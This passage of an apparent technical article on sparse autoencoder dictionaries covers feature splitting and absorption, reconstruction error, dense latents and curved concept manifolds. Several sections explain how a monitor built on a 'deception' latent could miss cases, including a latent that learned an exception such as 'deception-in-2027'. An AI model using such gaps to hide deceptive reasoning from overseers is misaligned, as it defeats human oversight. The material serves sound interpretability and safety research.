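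Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, one from Google and one based on Llama. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers rather than writing a reply as a chatbot does, and search engines use these numbers to find texts with similar meanings. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, and allowed more active latents in the larger dictionaries, from 32 up to 128. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 73 percent of the latents for one model and 69 percent for the other had a match in all five larger sizes, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. Dictionaries trained on different data, such as texts built from Wikipedia and texts from other sources, shared between 26 and 59 percent of their latents. When they used principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions along which data vary most, different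 datasets mostly shared no directions, and never more than 15 percent.

To test the third prediction, they used hierarchies of places, biological species and word beginnings, and looked for the latent that best matched each category. At every level, average recovery was best with dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Some parents disappeared and came back as the dictionary grew, which the prediction requires. For Google's model, the table shows how often the latent that best matched "begins with a" fired on inputs with each of four beginnings.

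| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had taken over most of those cases, and their directions were mixtures of the parent and the child, as the molecular account implies. But the dip vanished when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest. Splitting may therefore result mainly from overly tight sparsity limits and only secondarily from dictionary size. They suspect the same of the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, where the latents near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge included some for Alcatraz and other places in San Francisco. On their account, these latents are molecules that share San Francisco as a part. If they are right, a larger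 dictionary with the proper sparsity could do without the special designs other researchers have developed to preserve hierarchies.

These results weaken the case against canonical units, but they don't establish that atoms exist. The theory predicts only that "many" latents will be shared, and the two sides' evidence differs less than their conclusions. Paulo and Belrose regard an overlap of 30 to 42 percent as a sign that no universal list exists, while Peng and colleagues regard 26 to 59 percent as support for one. The second range is stronger evidence than it looks, because the training texts differed as well as the dictionaries, and because the older method did much worse. Still, close to a third of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had no match in at least one larger size. Persistent latents could also reflect combinations of concepts that are common in almost any collection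 of text. The theory also assumes the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, despite counterexamples such as the circle of weekdays. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary directions can trace such curves if their activities are correlated in the right way.

The biggest gap is between the kinds of model studied. An embedding model summarises a finished text, whereas the dictionaries of Leask and colleagues and of Paulo and Belrose describe what a text-generating model computes at each token as it predicts the next. Peng and colleagues name the activations of text-generating models as the natural next test. Nobody knows the right sparsity for a real model in advance, so if a parent concept fails to return, a defender of the theory can always attribute this to the sparsity setting.

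### What splitting would mean for "deception"

In an invented example, a dictionary of 16,000 latents has one labelled "deception". A dictionary of 65,000 has no such latent, but has separate ones for bluffing at cards, phishing emails, adultery in novels and feints in football. A safety team that had set an alarm on the "deception" latent would need at least four alarms after switching to the larger dictionary, and would still miss any kind of deceit that had no latent there.

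Whether the model has a general representation of deception depends on how the four directions relate. If each is an equal mixture of deception and its own setting, the cosine between any two is about 0.5, as for the blue square and the blue circle. The model would then represent deception in general even though the dictionary had no entry for it. According to the atomic theory, the entry should return in a larger dictionary or one with a looser sparsity limit. If the four directions are at right angles and no general latent appears at any size or sparsity, the model may have only separate representations that we group under the word "deception", as we use "jade" for two chemically different minerals.

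A cosine of 0.5 would still not show what the shared part represents. Bluffs, phishing, affairs and feints all involve one person knowing something that another does not. A researcher could isolate the common direction and measure it on texts about sealed ballots or medical confidentiality, where people withhold information without misleading anyone. If the direction were just as strong there, "secrecy" would be a better label than "deception".

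## Why does a feature with a clear label fail to fire where it should?

A clearly labelled latent can have poor recall, but measuring recall requires a list of the cases where the latent should fire, and few concepts have one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied a concept that has such a list, the first letter of a word. It found that a general latent often fails to fire when a more specific latent fires in its place, and named this failure "feature absorption".

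### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Each prompt gave the first letters of a few words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", and then asked for the first letter of another word. The researchers recorded the activation at that last word and trained a probe for each letter on 80 percent of the words, keeping the rest for testing. They then searched the dictionaries that Google DeepMind has published for this model to find the latent that best matched each probe. In every dictionary, these latents were worse than the probes at detecting first letters.

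One of them, latent 6510 in a layer 3 dictionary of about 16,000 latents, appears to detect words that start with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high. The "rain" latent described earlier, with a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 24 percent, would score only 0.38.

Latent 6510 fires on most words that start with S, but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and the probe correctly detects the S from the activation. A different latent, 1085, fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, compared with about 0.6 for latent 6510. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on other words, so the two contribute similar amounts of the S direction.

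A cosine of 0.12 is small enough to be an accident, so Chanin and colleagues tested whether the model uses this component. They ablated one latent at a time, meaning they set it to zero, and measured how much the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 lowered the relative score by more than 6 points, while ablating any other latent changed it by less than half a point. They then removed the S component from latent 1085's direction and ablated the rest, which was everything else the latent encodes about "short". This had no significant effect. The model's answer therefore depends on the S component, which this dictionary has stored in the latent for one word.

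The model represents "starts with S" well enough to answer questions about it, so the gap, like the one in the apostrophe latent, is not evidence against the concept. The gap may also affect attempts to control the model. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answers by switching off the latent for the true letter and raising the latent for another. The answers changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Words whose first letter is stored in another latent would probably resist this kind of edit, but the researchers did not test whether this explained the unchanged answers.

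### Why sparsity training leaves gaps

The word "short" always starts with S. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a parent direction p and "short" by a child direction c, both of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The activation on "short" is then p + c. As with the "blue square" latent, one merged latent can reconstruct this activation perfectly with an activity of √2, which reduces the sparsity (L1) penalty from 2 to about 1.41.

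In this case, however, the general latent remains. Most words that start with S have no latent of their own, so the dictionary still needs a general one, and training only has to keep it off when the word is "short". The encoder can do this with p − c as the general latent's weights. The result is 1 on a word such as "sugar", where p is present and c is not, and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short", so the latent does not fire there. Its decoder direction is still exactly p, so a researcher who inspected only the decoder would find a perfect representation of "starts with S".

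Chanin and colleagues checked this account on artificial data with four known features, all at right angles to each other in 50 dimensions. One feature was present 25 percent of the time and the other three 5 percent each. They trained an SAE with four latents, one for each feature. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made the second feature occur only with the first, still 5 percent of the time, and changed nothing else. The latent for the first feature stopped firing whenever the second was present, and the latent for the second took on a mixture of both directions. The two independent features were unaffected. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, an earlier account of these experiments, reports that the merged latent fires at 1.42, close to the predicted √2.

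This was about as easy a task as a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could have. The features were real, linear and sparse, they did not overlap, and the SAE had a latent for each. Even after training, though, a latent sometimes failed to fire where it should have.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The parent latent has encoder weights p − δc and decoder direction p. The child latent has encoder weights c and decoder direction c + δp. There are two cases to check:

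- If only the parent feature is present, the parent latent has an activity of 1 and the child latent 0, and the decoder returns p.
- If both features are present, the parent latent has an activity of 1 − δ and the child latent 1. The decoder returns (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c.

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases for any δ. When both features are present, the total activity is 2 − δ, so it falls as absorption rises. If both features are present in a fraction q of activations, and the parent alone in a fraction r, the average penalty is q(2 − δ) + r. In the artificial data, q is 0.05 and r is 0.20, so complete absorption reduces the penalty from 0.30 to 0.25 without making the reconstruction less accurate. The proof is based only on activities and leaves out the growing length of the child latent's decoder direction. If that length is included, the penalty when both features are present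 falls from 2 to 1.41 rather than to 1, but it still falls with every increase in absorption.

The proof compares only solutions of one form, so it doesn't show that training must end in complete absorption. In the artificial data, when the strength of the parent feature varied a little, its latent often fired weakly alongside the child's, which the researchers call partial absorption. In another test, the child feature occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time. With a weak sparsity penalty, the parent latent still fired when both features were present, at about 0.6 of its usual strength. With a penalty four times as large, it didn't fire. Complete absorption can therefore occur without a strict hierarchy if the sparsity penalty is strong enough.

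TopK dictionaries have no such penalty, but they keep only a fixed number of latents per token. Merging two latents therefore frees a place for a third, which improves the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in artificial data with this design too. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined TopK dictionaries for a Gemma model on tokens where a narrower latent fired and the general one did not. In dictionaries that keep 20 latents per token, the encoder still gave the general latent a positive value on 85 to 96 percent of these tokens, compared with 2 to 12 percent for a random latent. The general latent did not fire because other latents had higher values. A researcher who looked at the values before the cut-off would often see a trace of the general concept that the finished description leaves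 out.

### How often it happens

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues first had to separate it from harmless splitting. In one dictionary, one latent fires on words with a capital L and another on words with a small l. Together they detect the letter well, so neither has an unexplained gap. The researchers therefore collected a set of main latents for each letter, adding a latent whenever it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then found words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the main latents fired, and ablated the active latents. A word counted as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the second-largest by at least 1 point. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

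Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some they trained themselves for small models from Meta and Alibaba. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, which have a lower L0 (the average number of latents active on a token). Loosening the sparsity did not simply solve the problem, because latents from dictionaries with a high L0 tended to have high recall but low precision, the reverse of those with a low L0. They concluded that adjusting size and sparsity is not enough. Peng and colleagues were more optimistic about loosening the sparsity, which restored their latent for "begins with a", but they studied embedding models.

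The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate. It excludes words for which several latents share the absorption, and words on which the main latent fires only weakly. The method also cannot detect absorption beyond layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. Around layer 18, the model copies the first letter from the word's position to the position where it will write its answer. After that, ablating latents at the word's position has little effect, whether or not they have absorbed anything.

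*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) uses a later version of the test that avoids ablation and instead measures how much of the probe's direction each latent contributes. "Full absorption" means that none of the main latents fire and another latent supplies at least 40 percent of the probe's direction. "Mean absorption" also counts cases where the main latents fire but contribute too little, though it is stricter about which other latents qualify. The table gives the results for TopK dictionaries trained on GPT-2.

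| Latents | Full, L0 60 | Full, L0 120 | Full, L0 240 | Mean, L0 60 | Mean, L0 120 | Mean, L0 240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,288 | 17.0% | 14.5% | 11.1% | 11.0% | 13.8% | 15.4% |
| 24,576 | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| 49,152 | 25.5% | 17.9% | 16.0% | 12.0% | 13.2% | 19.3% |

Full absorption is closer to what Chanin and colleagues measured, and it mostly follows their pattern. It is lowest at the loosest sparsity, and at an L0 of 60 it grows with the dictionary. But mean absorption rises as sparsity loosens, and so, generally, does full absorption in a related design that fixes the number of active latents per batch of tokens. Wider and sparser dictionaries therefore absorb more in some designs and on some measures, but not in all.

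Absorption also occurs outside spelling. *Feature Hedging* (2025) gives the example of a latent for cities in the United States that fails to fire on New York and Detroit, which have their own latents. Dalili and Mahdavi measured absorption in ordinary text for ten families of related concepts, including countries, animals, colours and weekdays. In dictionaries of 24,576 latents with an L0 of 120, three existing SAE designs had mean absorption of 46 to 55 percent, higher than for first letters, and full absorption of 25 to 30 percent. Sparsity may not be the only cause, since models arrange some of these families, such as weekdays, in circles, which single directions fit poorly.

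### Is the absorbing latent a special case of the general one?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that the latents that absorb a letter are seldom special cases of it, unlike "short", which the explanation so far treats as a special case of "starts with S". They identified 7,067 absorbing latents in 31 dictionaries, and about half of the tokens these latents fired on did not begin with the absorbed letter. In one small dictionary, the main latent for S missed 682 test tokens. Other latents had absorbed 486 of them, and a single latent accounted for 306. That latent fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController". Other absorbing latents fire on a word and its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "zuhause", only some of which begin with the same letter.

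The general latents did not quite match their labels either. For each letter, the researchers took the narrowest latent that covered most of the letter's tokens. In 55 percent of cases, this latent covered almost all of those tokens but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. The latent for B, for instance, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries contain a concept close to "the letter near the start". On this view, S involves two overlapping concepts, "S near the start" and "st anywhere", and the dictionary uses the more specific one where both apply.

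This changes what the absorption rate measures, because the rate depends on a label that people chose. A latent can't fail to detect "starts with S" if it never quite detected that. But the ablation results for "short" don't depend on the label of latent 6510. They show that the model uses first-letter information and that a latent for a particular word carries it. So the label can be slightly wrong, and the latent can also miss some words that start with S.

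A latent can also fail to fire for reasons other than absorption. Across all the dictionaries that Zhang, Lin and colleagues studied, only 19 percent of the tokens that a letter's latent missed had been absorbed, although the share was 50 to 71 percent in the larger and sparser TopK dictionaries. Some of the rest were foreign words whose first letter the model represents weakly. The latent for B missed 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that the probe classified correctly, and only one had been absorbed.

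### When the general latent replaces the specific ones

Sparsity can also have the opposite effect, with a general latent replacing several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculated when this lowers the total loss. They consider a family such as apple, banana and pear, in which each member's direction is the sum of a shared "fruit" direction and a part of its own, which has length α and is at right angles to everything else. Suppose that k members are present at once. In their version of the loss, each active latent adds a fixed amount λ, however strongly it fires.

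Separate latents for the members rebuild the activation perfectly at a cost of λk. A single "fruit" latent costs only λ, but it loses the part that is specific to each member, which adds an error of α²k. The two costs are equal when λ reaches a critical value:

λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

If three fruits are present and α is 0.5, the critical value of λ is 0.25 × 3 / 2 = 0.375. When λ is 0.3, three separate latents have a total penalty of 0.9, which is lower than the single general latent's 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05. When λ is 0.5, the general latent has the lower penalty, at 1.25 compared with 1.5. When only one fruit is present, the general latent always has the higher penalty, because it loses detail without reducing the number of active latents.

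The formula predicted the changeover to within 15 percent in all 30 artificial settings tested, but this check compared the two costs directly and did not involve training. When the researchers trained dictionaries, the results matched the prediction closely in 12 of 16 settings. The evidence from a real language model, Pythia 160M, is mixed. Their preregistered test required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. They attribute this to their measure, which was distorted by family size. They then developed another measure and, without changing it further, applied it to families they had not used before. The correlations were −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. This supports the prediction, but only for one small model and with the second measure they tried.

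Zhang, Yuan and colleagues note that their formula does not predict the kind of gap that Chanin and colleagues found. The formula concerns the loss of specific concepts, whereas that gap is in the coverage of a general one. One dictionary could therefore fail to distinguish bluffing from lying, while another for the same model could have a deception latent that does not fire on bluffs.

### A latent for "intends"

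Suppose a dictionary has one latent labelled "intends" and another labelled "intends to deceive". Anyone who intends to deceive intends something, just as the word "short" starts with S. If the same pressures apply, the general latent may not fire when the intention is to deceive. Its strongest examples would show people planning holidays, applying for jobs and arranging to meet, which all fit the label and so would not reveal the gap. The usual labelling procedure also includes passages where the latent does not fire, but these are unlikely to reveal the gap either. If one passage in 10,000 describes an intention to deceive, a random sample of 100 passages where the latent does not fire has only about a 1 percent chance of including one.

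*Sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, a short post that presents the proof using elephants and animals, raises the same safety concern. The post gives the example of a latent that seems to detect deception but might have learned "deception-except-deception-in-2027". A monitor that relied on that latent would work in every test that did not include the exception.

A latent can also fail to fire when two features usually, but not always, occur together. People who promise something usually intend to do it, but some promises are insincere. In the artificial data, a child feature that occurred without its parent 5 percent of the time could still stop the parent's latent from firing if the penalty was strong. When the child occurred alone, only the merged latent fired, and its direction included the parent's. By analogy, a dictionary might represent sincere promises without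 using its "intends" latent, and add some of the "intends" direction to its representation of insincere ones.

All of this is inferred from work on first letters, artificial data and simple categories such as animals and colours. It assumes that the model has a general representation of intending, which the spelling experiments can't show. To test it, a researcher would follow the same steps as for "short": train a probe to detect intention, find passages where the probe is right but the "intends" latent doesn't fire, and check whether ablating some other latent changes the model's output about the character's plans. Labelling passages to train the probe would be harder than it was for spelling. Anyone can check whether a word starts with S, but people would disagree about whether habits, impulses and half-formed plans involve an intention.

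## What do dictionaries leave unexplained?

When one latent absorbs part of what another would represent, the dictionary still contains the information. But some of a model's activity isn't captured by any latent, some is captured only by latents that nobody can interpret, and some has a structure that only several latents together can describe. Any of these problems could explain why a search through a list of latents finds no belief or goal.

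### The part that no latent rebuilds

Researchers usually report the reconstruction error (the true activation minus the rebuilt one) as the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary doesn't explain. This share can differ greatly between layers of one model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured it for Google's dictionaries of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B, using prompts for simple tasks. The unexplained share was 6 percent at the first layer and 53 percent at layer 22. To trace how the model did the tasks, the researchers added the error back at every layer so that the model would give its normal outputs, which meant that part of what produced each answer had no label.

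Larger dictionaries have smaller errors, but the error may not shrink to zero. In 2024 OpenAI researchers fitted a formula to dictionaries for one layer of a GPT-4 model. As Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Geometric Wall*, it gives the error L of a dictionary with n latents as

L = A / nᵅ + B

where A, α and B depend on how many latents may be active at once. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. B is a floor that extra latents do not remove.

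Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what the remaining error consists of in published dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 activations to predict the error from the activation, then tested it on 97,000 others. The map explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variation in the error, depending on the dictionary, which suggests that SAEs consistently fail to learn certain regions of activation space. They called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In the middle layers, linear error shrank as dictionaries grew, while nonlinear error stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. Nonlinear error fell slightly in some other layers.

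One explanation is that linear error contains ordinary features that do not yet have a latent, while nonlinear error contains few of them. To test this, the researchers trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE for nonlinear error did modestly worse, leaving 59 percent of the variation unexplained compared with 54 percent for linear error, and its latents were slightly harder to label. Nonlinear error still matters to the model, because adding either part back to the rebuilt activation improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the same explanation. Dictionaries trained only on clinical text left a smaller error on such text than general dictionaries did, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear.

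### How a high score can hide a large error

The newest measurements show that the usual score can be misleading. On a few tokens, often including the first in a text, models produce enormous values that have little to do with the text's meaning. In some models, these values put as much as 99.9 percent of all variation along a single direction. A dictionary that reconstructed this direction perfectly but missed a third of the remaining variation would leave only about 0.03 percent of the total unexplained.

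In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found almost exactly this in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Their dictionaries explained 99.96 percent of the total variation but left 33 percent of the variation outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12 to 33 percent. When they removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the error outside that direction fell by a third for Qwen but by less than 5 percent for the others.

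These dictionaries were small, with four latents per activation dimension, and Delisle and Tan trained them on only five million tokens. Many published dictionaries don't have this problem. For Google's first Gemma dictionaries and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction was typically only 2 to 5 percent larger than the total error, partly because some developers rescale activations before training. For Google's newer Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, it was about twice the total error.

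### Latents that fire on many tokens or many topics

Some latents, which researchers call dense, fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and a few fire on about half. They are hard to label because the texts they fire on may have little in common. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reported several in GPT-2, including one that fires more strongly as a text goes on. Dense latents often came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which the researchers suspected was a failure of training.

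Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed the region of the activations that the dense latents covered, then trained a new dictionary, which had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the region covered by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared as before. Dense latents therefore come from the model's activations. Opposite pairs also make sense. A latent's activity can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents to cover both ends of a line. Some dense latents track a word's position in its sentence or paragraph, and others affect how confident the model's next prediction is. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

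One group of latents is especially hard to label. In one text, a latent fired on facts about a casino and its opposite fired on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues steered with pairs like this, the model's continuation usually moved towards the topic that the latent had marked in that text. A language model judged which of the two latents each continuation matched. It found at most about 5 percent of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, but 53 to 80 percent unclear when given examples from other texts. The latents may work like "the former" and "the latter", whose meaning depends on what came before, although the researchers could not rule out a fixed meaning too abstract to describe. If a model used latents like these to track whose point of view a passage takes, a fixed label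 would not reveal it.

Other latents remain polysemantic. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that this is predictable even in the best possible dictionary of limited size. If two concepts often occur together, using one latent for both reduces the error, much as the "blue square" latent reduces the penalty.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of dictionaries and found that the latents with the largest share of total activity were harder to interpret than the rest and more often duplicated one another. In a typical dictionary, the ten latents that fired most often supplied 7.8 percent of the activity on a token, and in some dictionaries over 30 percent. An average label score counts each latent equally, so it overstates how much of the model's activity has a clear label.

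A latent's influence on the output is also not a reliable sign that it means something. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart when training started from a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. An SAE can build the dominant direction from many different sets of latents whose other components cancel out, so removing any one latent leaves some of those components uncancelled. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on total activity, the share of top latents that recurred across seeds rose from 6 to 95 percent.

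### Seven days on a circle

A single direction represents how much of something is present, and some concepts can't be represented that way. If a model places the seven days at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday have the same first number, so the second is needed to distinguish them. With both numbers, adding two days is a turn of about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day.

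Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping latents with similar decoder directions. They call a feature irreducible if it does not split into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A location feature, for example, might split into independent features for latitude and longitude. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which showed that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

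Researchers call such curved shapes manifolds. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, April 2026) examines how dictionaries represent them. In the ideal case, a small fixed group of latents covers the space that contains the shape, and their activities give the position on it. Four latents could do this for a circle, two pointing in opposite directions along each axis, because a latent's activity can't be negative. Alternatively, each latent could fire on one stretch of the shape, so that together they cover it like tiles on a floor.

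The researchers first built artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, in 128 dimensions. Dictionaries of 512 latents came closest to the ideal when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer active, the shapes were split across unrelated latents, and with many more, each shape was divided among redundant ones. They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens, and kept only dictionaries that explained more than 85 percent of the variation. None of the designs used a compact group of latents, and explaining a shape took far more latents than the shape has dimensions. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on a particular final digit, and so once every ten years, while others marked the decade. A researcher who read the latents' labels one by one would have little reason to suspect that the years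 form an ordered line.

Bhalla and colleagues could still recover the shapes for temperature and colour from the dictionary by grouping latents according to whether they tended to fire together or to exclude one another. They also found a shape that nobody had looked for, which represents the degree of measurement error in scientific texts. But they consider this grouping unreliable, because many latents respond to several things.

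Curvature may also explain part of the error floor, because straight pieces never fit a curve exactly. Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes, and the SAEs rebuilt the flat ones almost perfectly. For shapes with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone accounted for 51 percent of the variation in the error that remained at the largest dictionary size. In 844 dictionaries covering every layer of two Gemma models, curvature also predicted how slowly the error fell as dictionaries grew. These results don't prove that any error would remain in an unlimited dictionary.

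The weekday circle may be less continuous than it looks. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved an early activation of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle in equal steps. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Naming an hour shifted the activation by at most 6 degrees, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. In ordinary text, activations clustered at the seven days, with empty space between them. Bhalla and colleagues had found smooth changes when they steered from one day to the next. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, since Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes when they steered close to the output. If the days are separate states, seven latents describe them reasonably well, but seven labels still leave out their order around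 the circle.

### When latents overlap

Latents also interact when the decoder adds them up. If two latents with activities f₁ and f₂ have directions of length 1, the squared length of their sum is

f₁² + f₂² + 2f₁f₂ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the directions. With both activities at 1 and a cosine of 0.5, the total is 3, and one third of it comes from the overlap. In September 2026 Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, proposed measuring the effective interference between two latents as the product of three numbers: the cosine between their directions, how often both are active, and the average product of their activities when they are. Two latents with similar directions that never fire together therefore do not interfere.

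Costa and Tolooshams trained four kinds of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia 160M, with 16,384 latents and about 40 active per token. During training, the latents' directions overlapped more and more. Effective interference still fell from an early peak, because the directions of latents that fired together moved apart, but it did not disappear. In dictionaries with the usual separate encoder and decoder weights, the positive and negative overlap terms had a combined size of 40 to 50 percent of the squared length of the reconstructed activation before they partly cancelled, and 15 to 25 percent after. A list of active latents and their strengths therefore omits a substantial part of how they combine. Costa and Tolooshams stress that their measure does not show whether latents are interpretable or whether the model uses the interactions, so it is not evidence of concepts hidden in the overlaps.

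### What an absence can show

If a researcher reads every label in a dictionary and finds none for "believes that the bridge is closed", the model could still represent this belief in the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct. A high overall reconstruction score would not rule this out, because a feature that occurs on one token in 10,000 and accounts for a tenth of the variation there contributes only 0.001 percent of the total.

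The belief could also be spread over many latents whose labels don't mention it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves for a simplified case that sparse dictionaries are biased towards concentrated signals. If a signal varies equally along 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, and only 50 latents can be active, each covering one direction, they can recover roughly a twentieth of the signal, or somewhat more if the active latents are the ones that cover its strongest parts. A single cue word, by contrast, needs only one latent. The belief could instead correspond to a region of activation space, as each weekday has its own place on the circle. A dictionary might cover that region with several latents that seem unrelated.

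Finding no latent for a feature is weaker evidence that the model lacks the feature when the dictionary is more likely to have missed it. Suppose the dictionary has a 60 percent chance of containing the latent if the model has the feature, and there is a 10 percent chance of finding a misleading latent if it doesn't. Someone who starts at even odds and finds nothing should lower the probability that the model has the feature from 50 to 31 percent. If the dictionary has only a 20 percent chance of containing the latent, the probability falls only to 47 percent. Nobody has measured these chances for beliefs or goals. They are probably higher for a common concept with its own word than for a particular belief about a bridge.

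The unexplained part is equally weak evidence that the belief is there, because dictionaries leave errors whether or not a model has beliefs. Delisle and Tan also trained SAEs on DINOv2, an image-only model that few people would credit with hidden beliefs. Those SAEs left 34 percent of the variation outside the model's dominant direction unexplained, about the same as for Qwen.

A more direct test is to train separate probes for the property on the full activation, the rebuilt activation and the error. If probes detect the property in the full activation and the error but not in the rebuilt activation, the dictionary has lost it. If no probe detects it even in the full activation, this is stronger evidence of absence than any list of latents, although a simple probe could still miss a property that the model represents in a complicated way.

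## Do language models learn concepts that no human word names?

Sometimes a latent fires on texts that seem to belong together, but no label fits them. The concept may be close to a human one but have different boundaries, much as botanists count tomatoes as fruit and cooks don't. It then needs a more careful label. Or people may be able to describe the concept but have no word for it, as English speakers can with the Dutch "gezelligheid", roughly the warmth and cosiness of good company. It then needs a longer label. Or it may be a concept that people don't yet grasp, as a beginner at chess can't see why a grandmaster gives up a queen. Nobody can label such a concept until somebody learns it.

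### The letter near the start

The clearest near misses come from spelling, where anyone can check whether a token starts with a given letter. In June 2026 Zhang, Lin and colleagues compared the 26 letters with the latents of 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a total of 936 dictionary-letter pairs. Of the narrowest latents that covered most of a letter's tokens, only 5 percent came close to matching the letter, and none matched it exactly. More than half were too broad. These typically had a recall of 0.97 but fired on 2.7 times as many tokens as start with the letter. A latent with exactly these values would have a precision of 0.97 / 2.7, or about 36 percent, so almost two thirds of the tokens it fired on would start with something else. When the researchers instead chose the latent with the best F1 score for each letter, the share of close matches was still 5 percent.

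Depending on the letter, the latent also fired on 25 to 90 percent of tokens with that letter in second place, but on only 3 to 27 percent of those with it in neither first nor second place. The researchers therefore describe the concept as roughly "the letter near the start". They tested four simple descriptions, including "the letter is among the first two" and "contains the letter", as well as rules written by a language model. None fit well against the whole vocabulary, with typical F1 scores of only 0.55 to 0.65. On a balanced sample, the usual kind of test, the model-written rules scored 0.73 and "contains the letter" scored 0.78. Such a sample hardly penalises a description for being too broad, so a label can score well on it and still cover the wrong tokens.

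These differences also disturb the relations between concepts. Every word that starts with "tw" starts with T, but the latent for "tw" tended to fall under the one for W, because "tw" has both letters near its start and the W latent is narrower than the T latent. Of 58,104 pairs in which one human category contains another, only 0.8 percent kept that order among the latents. But the latents' own order was often easy to understand. When a latent fired mostly on tokens that also activated a second latent, and the second fired on less than 1 percent of all tokens, the first was a kind of the second in 70 percent of cases. For example, latents for Reuters and CNN came under one for news media.

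All these boundaries belong to latents. The model itself can spell, so its own boundaries may be different. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives preliminary evidence that combinations of a dictionary's latents don't match human concepts either. When the researchers changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways, the changes in the set of active latents did not match the changes in meaning as people understand them.

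### A synonym for "short"

Some combinations of latents pick out a group of words that is easy to describe but has no everyday name. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found one latent for forms of "add" and another for verbs of arranging and sorting. The tokens on which both fired were verbs for adding, inserting, attaching, removing or deleting. A programmer might call these editing operations.

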